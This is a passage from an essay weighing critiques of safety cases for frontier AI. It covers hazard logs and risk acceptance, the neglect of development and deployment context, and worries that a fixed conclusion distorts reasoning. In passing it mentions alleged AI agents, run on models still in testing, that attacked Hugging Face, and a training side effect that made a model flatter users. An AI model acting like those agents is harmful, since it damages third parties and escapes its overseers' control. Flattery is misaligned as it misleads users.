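Feakins and colleagues have a more basic complaint about safety cases for frontier AI. As they reconstruct the usual argument, developers should write safety cases because safety-critical industries use them and have techniques that can be transferred to frontier AI. But if developers adopt the name without the techniques, the success of those industries gives no reason to trust the result.

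The techniques Feakins and colleagues have in mind start with hazards, or potential sources of harm. Engineers remove a hazard if they can, and otherwise reduce its likelihood or severity. They record what they did in a hazard log, and a named person decides whether to accept the remaining risk. This work continues throughout the system's life. Feakins and colleagues sketch how the process might apply to knowledge about chemical or biological weapons. A model picks up this knowledge from its training data, and the developer can't remove all of it because the dataset is too large. Further training can teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, and other safeguards can catch some of the failures. Somebody then has to accept the remaining risk, including side effects of the training, such as a model that flatters its users more.

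Feakins and colleagues find the research on frontier safety cases comparatively narrow. An influential framework by Clymer and colleagues assesses a system during a "deployment window" and gives much less attention to earlier decisions. Another paper goes directly from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without a warrant connecting the two. A third paper implies that a company's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues think these factors matter more as systems become more capable and harder to understand, which seems right.

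Habli and colleagues add that these cases usually examine what a model can do without considering where people will use it. Even a model that can help make a biological weapon leads to harm only if somebody has the motive and the materials. A case therefore needs claims about society as well as about the model. DeepMind's reviewers found the same gap when they had to ask where people would use the system.

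The lawsuit against OpenAI also supports the criticism, if its allegations are true. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models that OpenAI was still testing. Even a sound safety case for each released model would not have covered those test models, but a case that began with development would have needed a claim about the testing environment.

One reply is that this research is new and some of it already covers development. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that two of the papers they criticise briefly discuss such steps. Another reply is that a general-purpose model has no single operating context, so nobody can list the hazards of every use. This difficulty is real, but it does not justify developers ignoring their own use of their models, where they control the setting and hold the records.

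A third reply is that Feakins and colleagues haven't shown that their alternative works. Their example is a diagram with placeholders for evidence, such as an "X%" reduction in harmful answers. It shows where evidence about development and monitoring would go, but not whether anyone can obtain it or how large X would have to be.

The argument may also give too much weight to the practices of older industries. There is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents in any industry, so a developer that copied every traditional technique still couldn't cite the tradition as proof that its model is safe. The criticism is therefore most convincing as a point about honesty. A developer that has only tested a finished model shouldn't imply that it has done what an aircraft manufacturer does. Feakins and colleagues suggest that such a developer should describe its work differently. "Risk report"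 is a more modest name than "safety case", though evidence about the model's development would still be missing.

### Whether safety cases make people think worse

Ryan Greenblatt's objection that safety cases harm people's thinking would apply even to a developer that used all the traditional methods. In a 2025 post, *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short*, he also argued that companies probably won't manage to write highly convincing cases if very powerful AI arrives within a few years.

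The worry is plausible, because a team that needs a safety case before it can release a product knows which conclusion it has to reach. The forensic psychologists had much less at stake, and they still scored the same files differently depending on who had hired them. The format may also stop people from saying what they believe. An engineer who thinks there is a 5% chance of disaster has no natural place to write that in a document whose top-level claim is that the system is acceptably safe.

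Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case collects evidence throughout development, but this helps only developers that start early. A better answer is that evidence without an argument has drawbacks too. OpenAI's system card contains a lot of evidence, but readers have to supply much of the reasoning that connects it to a conclusion, and they may do so badly. Anthropic wrote its reasoning down, so METR could accept the conclusion and still explain what was wrong with the argument.

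Greenblatt's objection therefore applies mainly to fixing the conclusion in advance. Developers could keep the structured argument but change the question from "Why is this safe?" to "How large is the risk, and why do we think so?" Staff who disagree with the official estimate could add their own estimates. Anthropic's pilot report partly takes this approach, since it concludes that a risk exists and describes its size, though only in words.

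Readers have reason to be suspicious if every published report concludes that the risk is low. The released models may all have been safe enough, or companies may be unwilling to publish any other conclusion. A developer could help readers tell which is true by also publishing its reports on models it decided not to release.
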